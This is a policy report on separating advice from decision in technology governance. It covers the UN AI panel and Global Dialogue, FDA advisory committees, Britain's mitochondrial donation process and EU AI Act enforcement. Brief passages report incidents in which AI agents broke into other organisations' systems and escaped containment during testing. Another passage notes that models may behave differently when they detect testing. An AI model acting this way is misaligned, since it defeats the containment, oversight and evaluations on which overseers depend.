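In Pitkin's terms, the panel's members have authorisation from most of the world's governments, and they resemble the world's population in region and gender more than the leadership of any AI company does. But nobody instructs them, so a Nigerian member does not speak for Nigeria. The resolution leaves open how the panel will make decisions. Britain's delegate asked the members to agree on how they would handle differences of opinion and to publish the procedure. The procedure matters because a panel that needs all 40 members to agree could produce much blander reports than one that publishes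 dissents.

The panel produces one main report a year, which the resolution requires to be relevant to policy but "non-prescriptive". The first took three months, according to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026). Panel members can assess the evidence that a type of model helps people build weapons, but they cannot tell a government to block it. Their influence depends on who uses the findings. Civil society groups soon quoted the panel's doubts about whether existing liability law can hold multinational companies responsible for harm from their AI products. A legislator drafting a liability bill could do the same, and such a finding might eventually change how much a company pays for a careless release.

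### What the Global Dialogue produced

The first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Delegations from 163 countries and more than 1,000 other organisations attended, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. It puts attendance at more than 3,000, while other accounts range from 2,200 to more than 4,200.

The main product was a summary. The two ambassadors who chaired the event, from El Salvador and Estonia, drafted it themselves, and no government had to agree to its wording. As UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* describes it, the chairs saw "emerging convergence" in four areas:

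- AI holds promise for development if countries weigh its risks and build capacity
- gaps in computing power, data and skills decide which countries benefit
- human rights, and especially the protection of children, matter throughout the life of an AI system
- no government, company or institution can govern AI alone

Few delegates would have objected to any of these, and none specifies what a company must do before it releases a model. There was also less agreement on the third than the list suggests. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) finds no mention of human rights in the written statements of Japan, Türkiye or the Group of 77 and China, a large bloc of developing countries. The EU, Australia and Uruguay referred to human rights law. Uruguay had spoken for the Group of 77 in the General Assembly five months earlier, so even a country that speaks for a bloc may care about something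 the bloc's common position leaves out.

The comparison argues that access to AI technology is the one recurring theme on which the Dialogue could deliver commitments. This is plausible because most of the governments present have citizens who want to use AI products but no frontier developer to regulate.

Groups outside government had seats at the Dialogue and some opportunity to speak. In the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), five coalitions welcomed the Dialogue but said that opportunities to engage directly with governments were limited and that women and Indigenous peoples were among the underrepresented groups. They asked for confirmation of speakers' places on the list, at least two weeks' notice of changes to panels, and a way for people who never got the floor to contribute. They also asked the chairs to record support for banning or suspending certain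 uses of AI, such as biometric mass surveillance, but the four areas of convergence do not include a ban.

Governments will have a further advantage in the second Dialogue, which meets in New York in May 2027. Its chairs must hold intergovernmental consultations to agree on "common understandings" about priorities. Under the resolution, the chairs should take other groups' contributions into account, but the agreement will be between governments. These understandings will feed into a UN review of its wider agreement on digital technology, at which the General Assembly may also decide whether the panel and the Dialogue continue. Funding is another constraint, because the UN gave the process no new regular budget and it relies partly on voluntary contributions.

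The Dialogue can influence which problems governments discuss and perhaps where they send aid for computing and training. It had no part in the US administration's decision, made the day after the delegates finished, to clear OpenAI's GPT-5.6 for a broad launch.

### Forty initiatives outside AI

Multistakeholder bodies in other industries are much older, and many had more to decide. From the 1990s, companies and campaigners created joint schemes to certify products or set rules for factories, farms and mines. MSI Integrity, a nonprofit that began at Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, spent a decade studying them. Its report *Not Fit-for-Purpose* (2020) covers 40 initiatives, which had more than 10,000 corporate members between them.

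The researchers included initiatives that had a multistakeholder governing body, set international standards affecting human rights, and had some way to assure outsiders that members complied, such as monitoring or a complaints procedure. They examined how widely the standards applied, how the initiatives checked compliance, what happened to complaints, and what evidence existed of any effect on people's rights.

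The researchers concluded that the "grand experiment has failed". They judged that the initiatives had not held companies accountable for abuses, protected the people at risk or given victims effective ways to obtain a remedy. Few initiatives included the people at risk, such as workers and local communities, on their governing bodies. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Rethinking MSIs* quotes both this conclusion and the researchers' qualification that such initiatives could still be important, even necessary, for learning, dialogue and building trust, provided nobody relied on them to protect human rights. The researchers wanted governments to regulate companies more.

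One of a series of responses to the review, in the Harvard International Human Rights Clinic's *Rethinking MSIs*, asks in its title whether it is time to bury these initiatives and answers "not so fast". It points out that the pandemic and the Black Lives Matter movement had exposed grave weaknesses in national as well as global governance. That is a fair objection to simply leaving the work to governments. A factory inspection scheme with serious faults may still be better than nothing in a country whose government does not inspect factories.

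The review also cannot isolate the effect of broad participation, because it looked at 40 multistakeholder initiatives without a matched set of schemes run by companies alone or by a small group of experts. Voluntary membership could explain much of the failure, since a company that dislikes a strict standard can leave or never join, whether a broad or a narrow board sets it.

### Weak because broad, or broad because weak?

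There is some evidence that broad participation weakens what a body produces. Access Now blamed members' disagreements for the Partnership's unhelpful publications, and the points of agreement in Geneva were ones almost anyone could accept. In both cases, though, people were looking for common ground among participants who could not outvote one another.

The General Assembly is at least as varied as the Dialogue, but it decides by vote, so it was able to reach a clear decision on the panel in a single afternoon, over the objection of the country where most of the leading AI companies are based. The question was easy for most delegates, who only had to approve a list that somebody else had prepared, and no company lost money as a result. Still, the contrast suggests that broad bodies reach vague conclusions more because they need consensus than because they have many participants.

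The better-supported explanation for these institutions' weakness is that they are seldom given decisions to make. Companies did not need the Partnership's consent to sell facial recognition, and they do not need a vote in Geneva to release a model. The initiatives that MSI Integrity reviewed come closest to an exception because their governing bodies set standards, but they depended on companies choosing to take part.

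Powerful participants may also accept a broad membership because the body cannot bind them. If the Partnership's board could have halted a product, its founding companies would probably have been less willing to give nonprofits half the seats. The United States opposed the UN panel even though the panel can only write reports. If this explanation is right, broad bodies would tend to be weak even if breadth did no harm. Their record would then be poor evidence of how well or badly a broad body with real authority would decide, because hardly any have had such authority.

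## How do medicines and fertility regulators separate advice from decision?

Drug and fertility regulators consult many outsiders about a new product or technique but leave the decision to a few people with the legal power to make it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has consulted public committees in roughly their present form since 1972. Its officials usually follow the committees' votes, though they don't have to, and in 2025 they nearly stopped asking for votes. Britain's Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA) spent years consulting scientists and the public about one new technique, but Parliament decided whether to allow it at all.

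### Who sits on an FDA committee

The FDA has about 30 advisory committees, most of which cover a class of products such as cancer drugs or vaccines. GAO's *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026), a report by Congress's auditors, examines the two that review opioid painkillers. Each has 11 core voting members. Most are specialists in subjects such as anaesthesia or statistics, and one represents consumers. Each committee may also have a non-voting member who represents industry. For a particular meeting, the FDA can add temporary members who know the disease in question.

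FDA advisory committees often include patients too. *Patient and Consumer Reps on FDA Advisory Committees* (Millman, 2026) describes a study of nearly 240 voting meetings between 2013 and 2022, which had on average one patient representative and one consumer representative each. At almost 40% of the meetings, at least one of these representatives had active ties to an advocacy group that drugmakers funded. At 11%, the group had received money from the company whose product the committee was reviewing. These figures don't show whether the ties changed anyone's vote. But patient representatives are there partly to protect patients from bad drugs, and having the same illness as those patients does not make them independent of the company selling the drug.

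The FDA chooses most of its own advisers and decides which of them have a conflict of interest. Across 17 opioid meetings, its checks excluded members 15 times, and seven times it let someone take part despite an apparent lack of impartiality. According to GAO, the agency has not issued guidance on how it judges financial conflicts, more than 13 years after a law required it to.

### From public vote to signature

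FDA staff write the questions for the committee, and the agency publishes its own analysis alongside the company's. At the meeting, both sides present their evidence and members of the public can speak. The committee members then vote simultaneously by pressing buttons. Afterwards, each member's name and vote go on the record, and members take turns explaining their choices. Voting at the same moment stops early votes from swaying later ones, which was a serious problem in the Bonn charity experiment when people chose in turn.

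An official makes the decision. For a wholly new drug, this is normally the director of the FDA office responsible for that branch of medicine, who signs the approval letter. Committee members' votes never decide the outcome, so members can disagree or be wrong without making it harder to find out who approved the drug.

Outsiders can also examine the official's reasoning. The US Food and Drug Administration must disclose its approval package 30 days after approving a new drug (MacGregor, Zhang and colleagues, 2020, *Disagreements Within the US Food and Drug Administration*). The package includes the agency staff's scientific reviews, so outsiders can read the objection of a staff statistician who opposed the approval.

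### How often officials depart from the vote

Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions*, examined 376 voting meetings from 2008 to 2015 and found that the FDA's final action differed from the committee's recommendation in 22% of them. Brennan (2019), in *When FDA and Advisory Committees Disagree*, reports that the agency was stricter than its advisers in 62 of these cases and more lenient in 21.

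Officials were more likely to depart from a committee's advice when its members were divided. Media coverage and statements by public speakers made no detectable difference to how often they did so.

Zhang's team followed each case for only a year, so these figures may overstate how much more cautious the FDA is than the experts it consults. Of the 48 new products that the agency refused after a favourable vote, 29 later won approval. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) covered 2010 to 2021 and checked the outcomes of votes on new drugs twice, after a year and again in November 2022.

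| Departures from votes on new drugs | One year after the vote | By November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Committee voted yes, FDA had not approved | 22 of 149 | 5 of 147 |
| Committee voted no, FDA had approved | 8 of 66 | 20 of 60 |

After a year, most departures were on the strict side, as Zhang's team had found. With longer follow-up, four out of five were approvals after a no vote. (The later column leaves out eight votes that a second vote on the same drug replaced.)

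When the FDA approved a drug after a no vote, the approval typically came 700 days after the vote, compared with 74 days after a yes vote. A company can collect a lot of new evidence in that time, so a late approval does not necessarily mean that officials ignored their advisers. But the FDA seldom asked the committee to review the new evidence. In the eight cases where a committee voted on a drug a second time, the second vote was favourable and the FDA approved the drug.

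The two studies also differ on safety actions, such as adding a warning to a drug already on sale. In Zhang's sample, the FDA departed from 13 of 27 votes on safety actions. In 12 of those it was more lenient than the advisers, usually because it had not acted within a year. Daval and colleagues found agreement in 23 of 26. Their study covered different years and gave the agency longer to act, so some of the refusals in Zhang's sample may have been delays, though delays still matter to people taking the drug in the meantime.

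Overall, the FDA's actions matched 88% of the votes in Daval's study, but this figure doesn't show how much the advisers influenced the agency. Advisers may have persuaded officials, guessed what officials were already planning, or been picked by officials because they would agree. Daval and colleagues mention all three possibilities, and disputed cases are more useful for distinguishing between them.

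### Aducanumab

Biogen developed aducanumab, sold as Aduhelm, to treat Alzheimer's disease by clearing amyloid, a protein that forms plaques in patients' brains. In March 2019 the company stopped two large trials because an interim analysis suggested both would fail. A later analysis with more data found that patients on the high dose in one trial had declined 22% more slowly than those on a placebo, but the other trial still showed no benefit.

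The main question before an FDA committee in November 2020 was whether the successful trial could serve as the primary evidence that the drug worked, given that the other trial had failed. Ten members voted no, one was uncertain and nobody voted yes.

In June 2021 the FDA approved the drug anyway, through accelerated approval, which allows a drug onto the market if it changes a biological marker that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients. The marker was amyloid plaque, which aducanumab clearly reduced. The approval therefore depended on whether removing plaque was likely to help patients. The committee had never voted on that question, and an FDA official had said at the meeting that the agency was not relying on plaque to predict a benefit.

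Three committee members resigned. One was Aaron Kesselheim, a Harvard professor who later helped write the Daval study, so the concern in that study about overruled committees comes partly from someone who had served on one. The FDA's acting commissioner asked for an independent investigation into her staff's dealings with Biogen, and congressional investigators later called the approval process "rife with irregularities". Some large hospitals refused to give patients the drug. In 2022 Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, limited coverage to patients in clinical trials, although Biogen had already halved the price from $56,000 a year. Biogen abandoned aducanumab in January 2024.

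The committee could not stop the approval, but its vote seems to have made the approval much less valuable to Biogen. The vote gave hospitals and insurers a public, expert assessment that did not come from the company or from the officials who had overruled it. The known trial results would have raised doubts without the vote, but refusing a drug the FDA has approved is easier when ten of its eleven advisers have said no.

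The officials also had a case. Patients with a fatal disease and no good treatment may reasonably accept a drug that might not work, and how much uncertainty to accept is a value judgment. The theory about plaque also has more support now than it did in 2021. A similar drug, lecanemab, slowed decline in a large trial, and in 2023 a committee voted unanimously that the trial had confirmed the drug's benefit, though this does not show that aducanumab worked. The officials could have taken their new argument back to the committee before acting on it, which would have delayed the decision by a few months.

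### What happened when the FDA stopped asking

RAPS, a society for people who work in regulation, notes that the FDA has complete discretion over whether to convene an advisory committee for a drug. Before 2025, the agency had increasingly chosen not to. Committees reviewed over half of the new drugs approved in 2010, but 6% of those approved in 2021.

The FDA held fewer public advisory meetings under the second Trump administration. Lawrence (2026), in *As controversial decisions mount, FDA shuns public advisory meetings*, counted 14 in 2025, down from 38 the year before. In September 2025 George Tidmarsh, the head of the FDA's drug centre, said he wanted to stop holding committee votes on individual drugs. In KFF Health News' *Under Trump, FDA Seeks To Abandon Expert Reviews of New Drugs*, he said the meetings took a tremendous amount of work and had become redundant because the agency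 now published its drug rejection letters.

Meetings do cost companies money, and one company told Lawrence that it had spent millions preparing for a meeting that the FDA then cancelled. But a rejection letter is a poor substitute for a meeting, because it comes after the decision. Peter Lurie, a former FDA official, described a committee as the agency asking for "your input before we decide". Marty Makary, the commissioner in 2025, once held a similar view. In 2022, before joining the agency, he called the FDA's approval of Covid boosters for teenagers without consulting its vaccine committee "a slap in the face to science".

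The dispute over UniQure's experimental treatment for Huntington's disease shows what can replace a public meeting. In March 2026 the administration held a private press call on which a senior FDA official criticised the treatment anonymously. When reporters asked about advisory committees, he complained that they were slow and costly and that members did not prepare. Some of that may be true, but the company could not question him, and readers could not find out who he was.

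Makary resigned in May 2026, and committees returned to major drug decisions that summer. *The FDA AdComm Reboot* (Rao, 2026) describes a committee meeting on 29 July about deramiocel, a cell therapy from Capricor for a muscle-wasting disease. After the last patient's final visit, the company had changed its plan for analysing the trial. When FDA staff used the original plan, the benefit was no longer statistically significant. The committee voted nine to three that the evidence was not good enough to support using the therapy for the heart problems the disease causes. *FDA again turns back Capricor Duchenne cell therapy* (Wu, 2026) reports that the agency rejected the therapy in November and accused Capricor of "serious data integrity violations".

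A day after the Capricor meeting, the same committee considered RP1, a treatment for advanced melanoma that the FDA had already rejected twice. The company said that tumours had responded in 33.6% of patients, while FDA staff put the figure at 15.7% under stricter assumptions. Patients, who had no vote, also spoke at the meeting, when they could still affect the result. The committee voted ten to three in favour, and the agency approved RP1 a week later with a published response rate of 24.2%. Rao thinks that the committee and the patients changed officials' minds. The timing supports her, and so does the agency's move away from its own figure.

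Bringing back committees doesn't guarantee independent advice. Three FDA officials told Lawrence that the White House now had to approve new members, which career staff used to do. In July a committee narrowly backed wider use of four peptides, unapproved drugs popular with followers of the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr. Fidler (2026) reports in *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides* that there was little evidence the drugs were safe or effective. Perrone (2026) had found in *FDA panel on peptides will include experts who promote the unproven chemicals* that some panellists promoted such products. If the FDA follows that vote, the next study of this kind will count the decision as agreement with outside experts.

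The FDA began recruiting more experts and consumer representatives in September (FDA, 2026). Whether it listens to them may depend on who is in charge. Its drug centre had five directors in 2025, and only some of them supported committees. *HHS names new acting FDA commissioner* (Bascom and Cooper, 2026) reports that Sara Brenner is taking over as the third person to head the whole agency in 2026.

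### Britain's decision on mitochondrial donation

Mitochondria supply cells with energy. They carry a few genes of their own, which children inherit from their mothers, and faults in those genes can cause severe or fatal disease. In mitochondrial donation, embryologists move the parents' main DNA from an egg or newly fertilised egg into a donor's, which has healthy mitochondria. About 0.1% of the child's DNA comes from the donor, and a daughter can pass it on to her own children.

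Some people objected to that inherited change on principle, whether or not the technique was safe. British law already prohibited it in treatment, though since 2008 Parliament had been able to lift the ban through regulations. The HFEA, which licenses fertility clinics, therefore faced both a scientific and a moral question.

It convened a small panel of experts to review the science. They published reports in 2011, 2013, 2014 and 2016, and found no evidence that the technique was unsafe but listed further experiments they wanted to see first.

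The HFEA ran a public consultation on the moral question in 2012. It held workshops where members of the public learned about and discussed the technique, surveyed a representative sample of about a thousand people, met patients, held open meetings, and put a questionnaire online for anyone to answer. People in the workshops and the survey were broadly favourable, but most of those who answered the online questionnaire were opposed. In 2013 the HFEA told ministers that there was general support for allowing treatment under strict regulation. Opponents complained that it had discounted the part of the consultation open to everyone.

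The HFEA was probably right to give the questionnaire less weight as a measure of opinion, because people with strong views are the most likely to fill one in. Workshops have a weakness too, since participants learn about the subject from material the organisers choose. The dispute was manageable because the HFEA had published the results of each part separately, so critics could cite its own figures against it.

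Parliament, rather than the expert panel or the public, decided whether to allow mitochondrial donation. In February 2015 the House of Commons voted 382 to 128 in favour, and the House of Lords agreed by 280 to 48. Voters could look up how their own MP had voted on a question of value, which they could not have done if a panel of embryologists had decided it.

Clinics still could not begin after the vote. The HFEA waited for the panel's fourth review, and in December 2016 it accepted the advice to allow cautious use where the risk of disease was high and patients had no suitable alternative. A clinic needs a licence, and an HFEA committee must also approve each patient. The committee must find a particular risk that her eggs or embryos carry faulty mitochondria and a significant risk that a child would develop serious disease as a result. Parliament wrote that test into the regulations, so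 the committee applies a rule that elected politicians chose.

The law also limits how far professionals can control the HFEA. Its chair and deputy chair cannot be, or ever have been, doctors, people who work with human embryos, or people who commission or fund research on them. At least a third, but fewer than half, of the other members must come from those groups. Ministers appoint the members, who do not speak for particular constituencies, so these rules do more to stop professional interests from dominating than to represent the public.

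A clinic in Newcastle received the first licence in 2017. In July 2025 its team reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that seven of the 22 women who had begun the treatment had given birth to eight children, and that another woman was pregnant. The level of the mother's faulty mitochondrial DNA in the babies' blood ranged from undetectable to 16%, well below the level at which disease usually appears. All eight were developing normally. Two had experienced health problems, which either responded to treatment or went away. Doctors are following the children as they grow up.

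These are good early results from a small number of children. They do not prove that the slow process was necessary, because nobody knows what a faster one would have produced. A woman who was 36 when the experts began their first review was about 42 when the clinic got its licence, which may have been too late for her. The process was also not always open. The public learned of the first births in 2023 through a newspaper's freedom of information request, because the HFEA was protecting the families' privacy.

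### When advice counts

In both countries, the advice had the most effect when the question was specific. FDA staff asked about the evidence for treating one disease with one product, and the HFEA's panel could name the experiments it wanted. A committee asked to discuss whether a technology is "responsible" will struggle to give advice specific enough for others to tell whether an official ignored it. But whoever writes the question has a lot of power. The committee reviewing Capricor's deramiocel did not vote on whether the treatment helped patients' arms and legs, and the committee reviewing aducanumab did not vote on whether removing plaque was likely to help patients. If officials later want to rely on an argument the committee wasn't asked about, they should have to go back and ask.

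The timing of advice matters as much. The RP1 committee met while the FDA could still change its mind, and the HFEA's experts got their extra experiments before any patient was treated under a licence. Meta, by contrast, had already chosen Community Notes when it asked its Oversight Board how to extend the system.

A public record gives advice some force even when the decision-maker rejects it. Anyone could read how the aducanumab committee voted and why, but the Axon board's vote became public only because departing members disclosed it.

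Officials should also have to explain why they departed from the advice. Otherwise the record shows little more than that they disagreed with the experts. Such a duty achieves little if a stock sentence satisfies it. The FDA's published reviews partly provide these explanations. American law also requires the agency to give reasons when it approves a wholly new drug without consulting a committee, but researchers whom RAPS quotes found that it offered only a "broad rationale".

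All of this depends on officials being required to seek advice. The FDA's advisory system was formally intact in 2025, but officials could still choose not to use it. British ministers could not have skipped Parliament's vote on mitochondrial donation, because the law required one. They also could not have filled the HFEA with embryologists. The most useful rules to put into law are probably those that set which decisions must go to advisers and who appoints them.

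### Where frontier AI differs

A drug company cannot sell a new medicine until the FDA approves it, so slow advice delays a product but does not expose anyone to it. AI companies can generally release a model unless someone stops them. Unless that changes, advice that takes too long will arrive after the release.

A committee reviewing AI models could easily take too long. The HFEA needed more than five years to get from its first safety review to allowing treatment. The FDA approved RP1 a week after the committee voted, but had first received it about 20 months earlier. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 broadly in July 2026 and by September was deciding about GPT-6.1 Astra. At that pace, a committee could not hold a full public meeting on every model, but it might on the few that are much more capable than earlier ones. The FDA has always been selective in this way, which is sensible as long as the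 people seeking approval do not choose which cases get a meeting.

Secrecy is a harder problem, because publishing a way around a model's safeguards can endanger people, while publishing the details of a failed cancer trial does not. The FDA can close a meeting in exceptional circumstances, but it closed only two of the 409 that Daval and colleagues studied. An AI committee might have to close far more of its discussions. It could still publish the question, each member's vote and reasons that leave out the dangerous details, but outsiders would have to take more on trust than they did with aducanumab, when they could read the trial data.

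AI tests are also much less mature than drug trials. Medical researchers have had decades to develop control groups, agreed measures of benefit and analysis plans that companies fix in advance. These methods allowed FDA staff to show that Capricor's result depended on a late change of plan. Even so, experts disagreed about deramiocel and RP1, and the agency and the company found response rates for RP1 that differed by a factor of two. AI developers have no comparably settled way to measure how much a model would help someone build a weapon, and a model may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. An AI committee would often have to judge whether the test was sound before it could interpret the result.

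A melanoma patient who argues for approving RP1 is largely accepting a risk for herself, because most of the danger falls on patients who choose to take it. But a customer who argues for releasing a model like Astra is partly accepting a risk for other people, who may never hear about the meeting.

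## How has consultation been separated from decision in AI?

The European Union has three advisory bodies on AI with more than 260 members in total, but the European Commission, the EU's executive, makes the enforcement decisions. AI companies have asked members of the public how models should behave, and chosen which answers to use. Nearly all of this consultation has concerned general rules. Developers still decide whether to release a particular model, although since August 2026 the Commission has been able to act against models on the EU market.

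### What the Commission can do about a model

The EU's AI Act sets rules for general-purpose AI models, and the European Commission's AI Office supervises the companies that make them. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will use more than 10²⁵ operations in training. The Act presumes that such a model has the "high impact capabilities" that create systemic risk, so its developer must test it, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. Even such a developer can release its model without the Commission's approval, unlike a drug company, which needs the FDA's approval before it can sell a new drug.

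The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, explains in its guide to them that the Commission can demand documents, test a model, and request that the developer correct a breach or reduce a risk. Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, it can also request that a company restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The word "request" makes this sound optional, but a company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Google's parent, Alphabet, 3% would exceed €9 billion, according to Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

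Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) reports that the AI Office prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues" and use its formal powers if these fail. If, during a formal dialogue, a company offers commitments to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the case.

On paper the Commission is fairly accountable. A company can challenge a fine before the EU's Court of Justice, and the European Parliament can dismiss the Commission, but only by removing all the commissioners at once, which is a drastic response to one bad decision about an AI model. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, answers questions about enforcement in public, but the Act gives the powers to the Commission as a whole.

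### Three advisory bodies

| Body | Members | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| AI Board | One representative of each of the 27 member states | Advise the Commission and help to coordinate national policies |
| Advisory Forum | 174 selected members and five permanent ones | Give opinions when the Commission or the Board asks |
| Scientific Panel | 60 independent experts | Alert the AI Office to a risky model, and ask it to demand information |

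The EU has in effect given governments, interested groups and technical experts separate bodies, where a single representative board would mix them together. Governments sit on the Board. Companies, campaigners and academics sit on the Forum, which drew more than 700 applications, according to the European Commission's *AI Advisory Forum*. The Forum's permanent members are the EU's agencies for fundamental rights and cybersecurity and three standards organisations. The Panel provides technical expertise, and its members must have no conflict of interest with a model developer, so a developer can argue its case in the Forum but cannot put its own staff on the Panel.

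The European Commission appointed the Scientific Panel of Independent Experts in June 2026 for two years. According to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), the Panel's rules guarantee a seat to each EU country and a few close neighbours, and allow no more than three experts from any one country. Members serve in a personal capacity and may not take instructions from anyone.

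Unlike most advisers in the earlier cases, the Panel can force the decision-maker to consider a question. If a majority of its members suspect that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, they can send the AI Office a "qualified alert". The Office must then decide within two weeks whether to use its powers. It can decide to do nothing, but it must answer the alert, whereas Axon could leave its ethics board without an answer. A third of the members can also ask the Office to demand information from a developer, though the Office may refuse.

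People outside these bodies have weaker ways to influence them. A company that builds products on someone else's model can complain to the AI Office. A citizen can complain to a national regulator, which must take the complaint into account and can ask the Commission to act. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office has also opened a complaint tool and a whistleblower channel.

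### The first enforcement cases

The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to do so. By October it had also sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents in which their AI agents broke into other organisations' systems. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the Office judged the documents insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

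The Panel's members met on 9 October to discuss the incidents and then, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, contributed to the requests sent to the companies. The companies had to describe every case in which a model had escaped containment, say whether it had affected the EU, and explain what they had changed since. Involving the Panel in this way is a good use of advisers, since sixty specialists are more likely than a few officials to spot what a company has left out, and the Office remains responsible for sending the requests and judging the replies.

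It is less clear whether the Commission could act on what it learns. The break-ins happened during testing, and lawyers whom Constantin cites argue that the Act's research exemption puts testing outside the Office's authority. The Act applies to companies that put a model on the EU market. If the lawyers are right, the Commission could recall a model from customers but could do little about the same model during testing. The definition of a deployment decision would again be too narrow to cover the models behind the Hugging Face break-in.

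The Office may also have too few people. Christoph wrote in May that its unit for the riskiest models was small, and cited the think tank Pour Demain's recommendation that it have at least 160 staff supervising general-purpose models by 2030. An alert from the Panel is of little use if nobody in the Office has time to investigate it properly within two weeks.

### Fourteen hundred people and one code

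The EU AI Act states developers' duties in general terms and leaves the detail to a code of practice. Signing the code is voluntary, but it gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies with the Act. The AI Office organised the drafting, which was probably the largest consultation so far on how companies should manage the risks of frontier models.

Nearly 1,000 participants joined the opening session on 30 September 2024, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. They included model developers, companies that use the models, campaigners, copyright holders and academics. None had a vote on the text. The AI Office divided the work among four groups and appointed 13 independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs, who wrote the drafts.

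The first draft came out in November 2024, after a written consultation that drew nearly 430 submissions. The second followed on 19 December and the third on 11 March 2025. After each draft, participants could speak at online meetings, question the chairs, answer polls and send written comments. The final version appeared on 10 July, about two months late.

The schedule left little time to deal with so many views. Participants had less than four weeks, including Christmas, to comment on the second draft. The chairs wrote in the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) that they had concentrated on clarifications and essential details because they had received comments on the first draft only a short time before.

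In a closing letter that the picture agencies' association CEPIC reposted in *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the AI Office counted more than 1,400 participants, 18 meetings and over 1,600 written responses to the three drafts of the code. That is roughly 530 responses per draft, so unless many participants joined late, well over half probably sent nothing in a typical round.

The Commission and the AI Board endorsed the code on 1 August 2025, according to Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force*. This was the only point at which the Board had more than an advisory role, because the Act originally had both bodies assess whether a code was adequate. A different wording of *Article 56*, which seems to reflect the 2026 amendments, has the Commission make the assessment alone but requires it to take "utmost account" of the Board's opinion.

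The participants, the drafters and the officials who approved the code had separate jobs, and outsiders could tell who had done what. Fourteen hundred people helped to specify how a developer should decide whether a model is safe enough to release, but the developer makes that decision. Under the code's safety chapter, it should go ahead only if it finds the systemic risks acceptable by criteria set out in its own safety framework. The AI Office can dispute the developer's conclusion.

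### Who had the chairs' attention

Industry groups mostly found the general-purpose AI code of practice too restrictive, while civil society and safety advocates thought the drafters had been too deferential to technology companies, according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*. Both sides might have complained even if one of them was right, so their complaints don't show that the drafters struck a fair balance.

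Model developers had their own workshops with the chairs in each round of drafting, as well as places in the general meetings. In April 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying, argued that this gave large technology companies privileged access. Other participants had to compete for attention in online meetings with hundreds of people, where they could often do little more than vote for one another's questions.

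The Commission promised transparency about the workshop discussions and justified the workshops by saying that developers were the code's main addressees. That is a sensible reason to talk to developers separately, because they know which tests are feasible and what those tests cost, but it doesn't explain why the people whom the models might harm should have had less of the chairs' time. The Office could have held similar workshops for them.

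The second draft of the code included large-scale illegal discrimination among the systemic risks that every signatory with a powerful model had to assess. The third draft moved it to a list of further risks for companies to consider, a change that civil rights groups strongly opposed. The final code kept four compulsory risks: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. But it also required signatories to look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, which partly addressed the critics' objection.

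Anyone can see these changes by comparing the drafts, but it is much harder to tell whose arguments caused them. The chairs may have accepted the companies' view, or decided independently that discrimination depends more on how someone uses a model than on the model itself. They could have settled the question by publishing a short reason for each major change.

Companies also had influence that campaigners lacked, because they could refuse to sign. A voluntary code that no developer signed would have been a failure for the Commission, and the chairs must have known it. Meta refused, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act, while Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed. Meta still has to obey the Act, and Christoph notes that companies outside the code can expect more requests for information.

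In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European businesses, including Airbus and Mistral, asked the European Commission to postpone major parts of the EU's AI Act for two years. The Commission refused, and the duties for general-purpose models took effect that August. A few months later, the Commission proposed delaying the Act's rules on high-risk systems.

The EU has since used a similar process for a second code, on labelling AI-generated content. The Commission and the Board found that code adequate in July 2026, according to Reed Smith's *Transparency obligations for AI-generated content*. Four of the first code's 13 drafters, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, now sit on the Scientific Panel. They know the text well, but they may be slow to notice faults in rules they wrote.

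### Asking the public how a model should behave

Most participants in the EU's process had a professional interest in the result. In 2023 Anthropic consulted ordinary people in an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI. The company trains its Claude models partly on a "constitution", a list of principles that its staff had put together. With the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, it asked about 1,000 American adults, chosen to resemble the population in age, sex, income and region, to help write another.

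Participants used Polis, an online tool where people vote on short statements and can add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements, such as rules about honesty or fairness, and cast 38,252 votes. The software sorted participants into two groups by how they voted. The researchers ranked each statement by multiplying the share of one group that agreed with it by the share of the other, which favors statements that both groups like.

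If the two groups are the same size, a statement with 95% support in one and 45% in the other has 70% support overall and scores 0.43 (0.95 × 0.45). A statement with 68% support in each group scores 0.46, so it ranks higher although fewer people agree with it. This scoring protects the smaller group from being outvoted, but it also removes the questions on which people disagree most. The statements that failed included one that put individual liberty ahead of collective welfare and another that put the common good ahead of individual rights.

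Anthropic's researchers then merged similar statements and rewrote them for training. About half of the ideas in the public's constitution overlapped with those in the company's. The public put more emphasis on objectivity and accessibility. The researchers trained a small model on each constitution. The two models did about equally well on language and mathematics tests, and people found them equally helpful and harmless. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less bias on a test covering nine social characteristics, such as age and disability.

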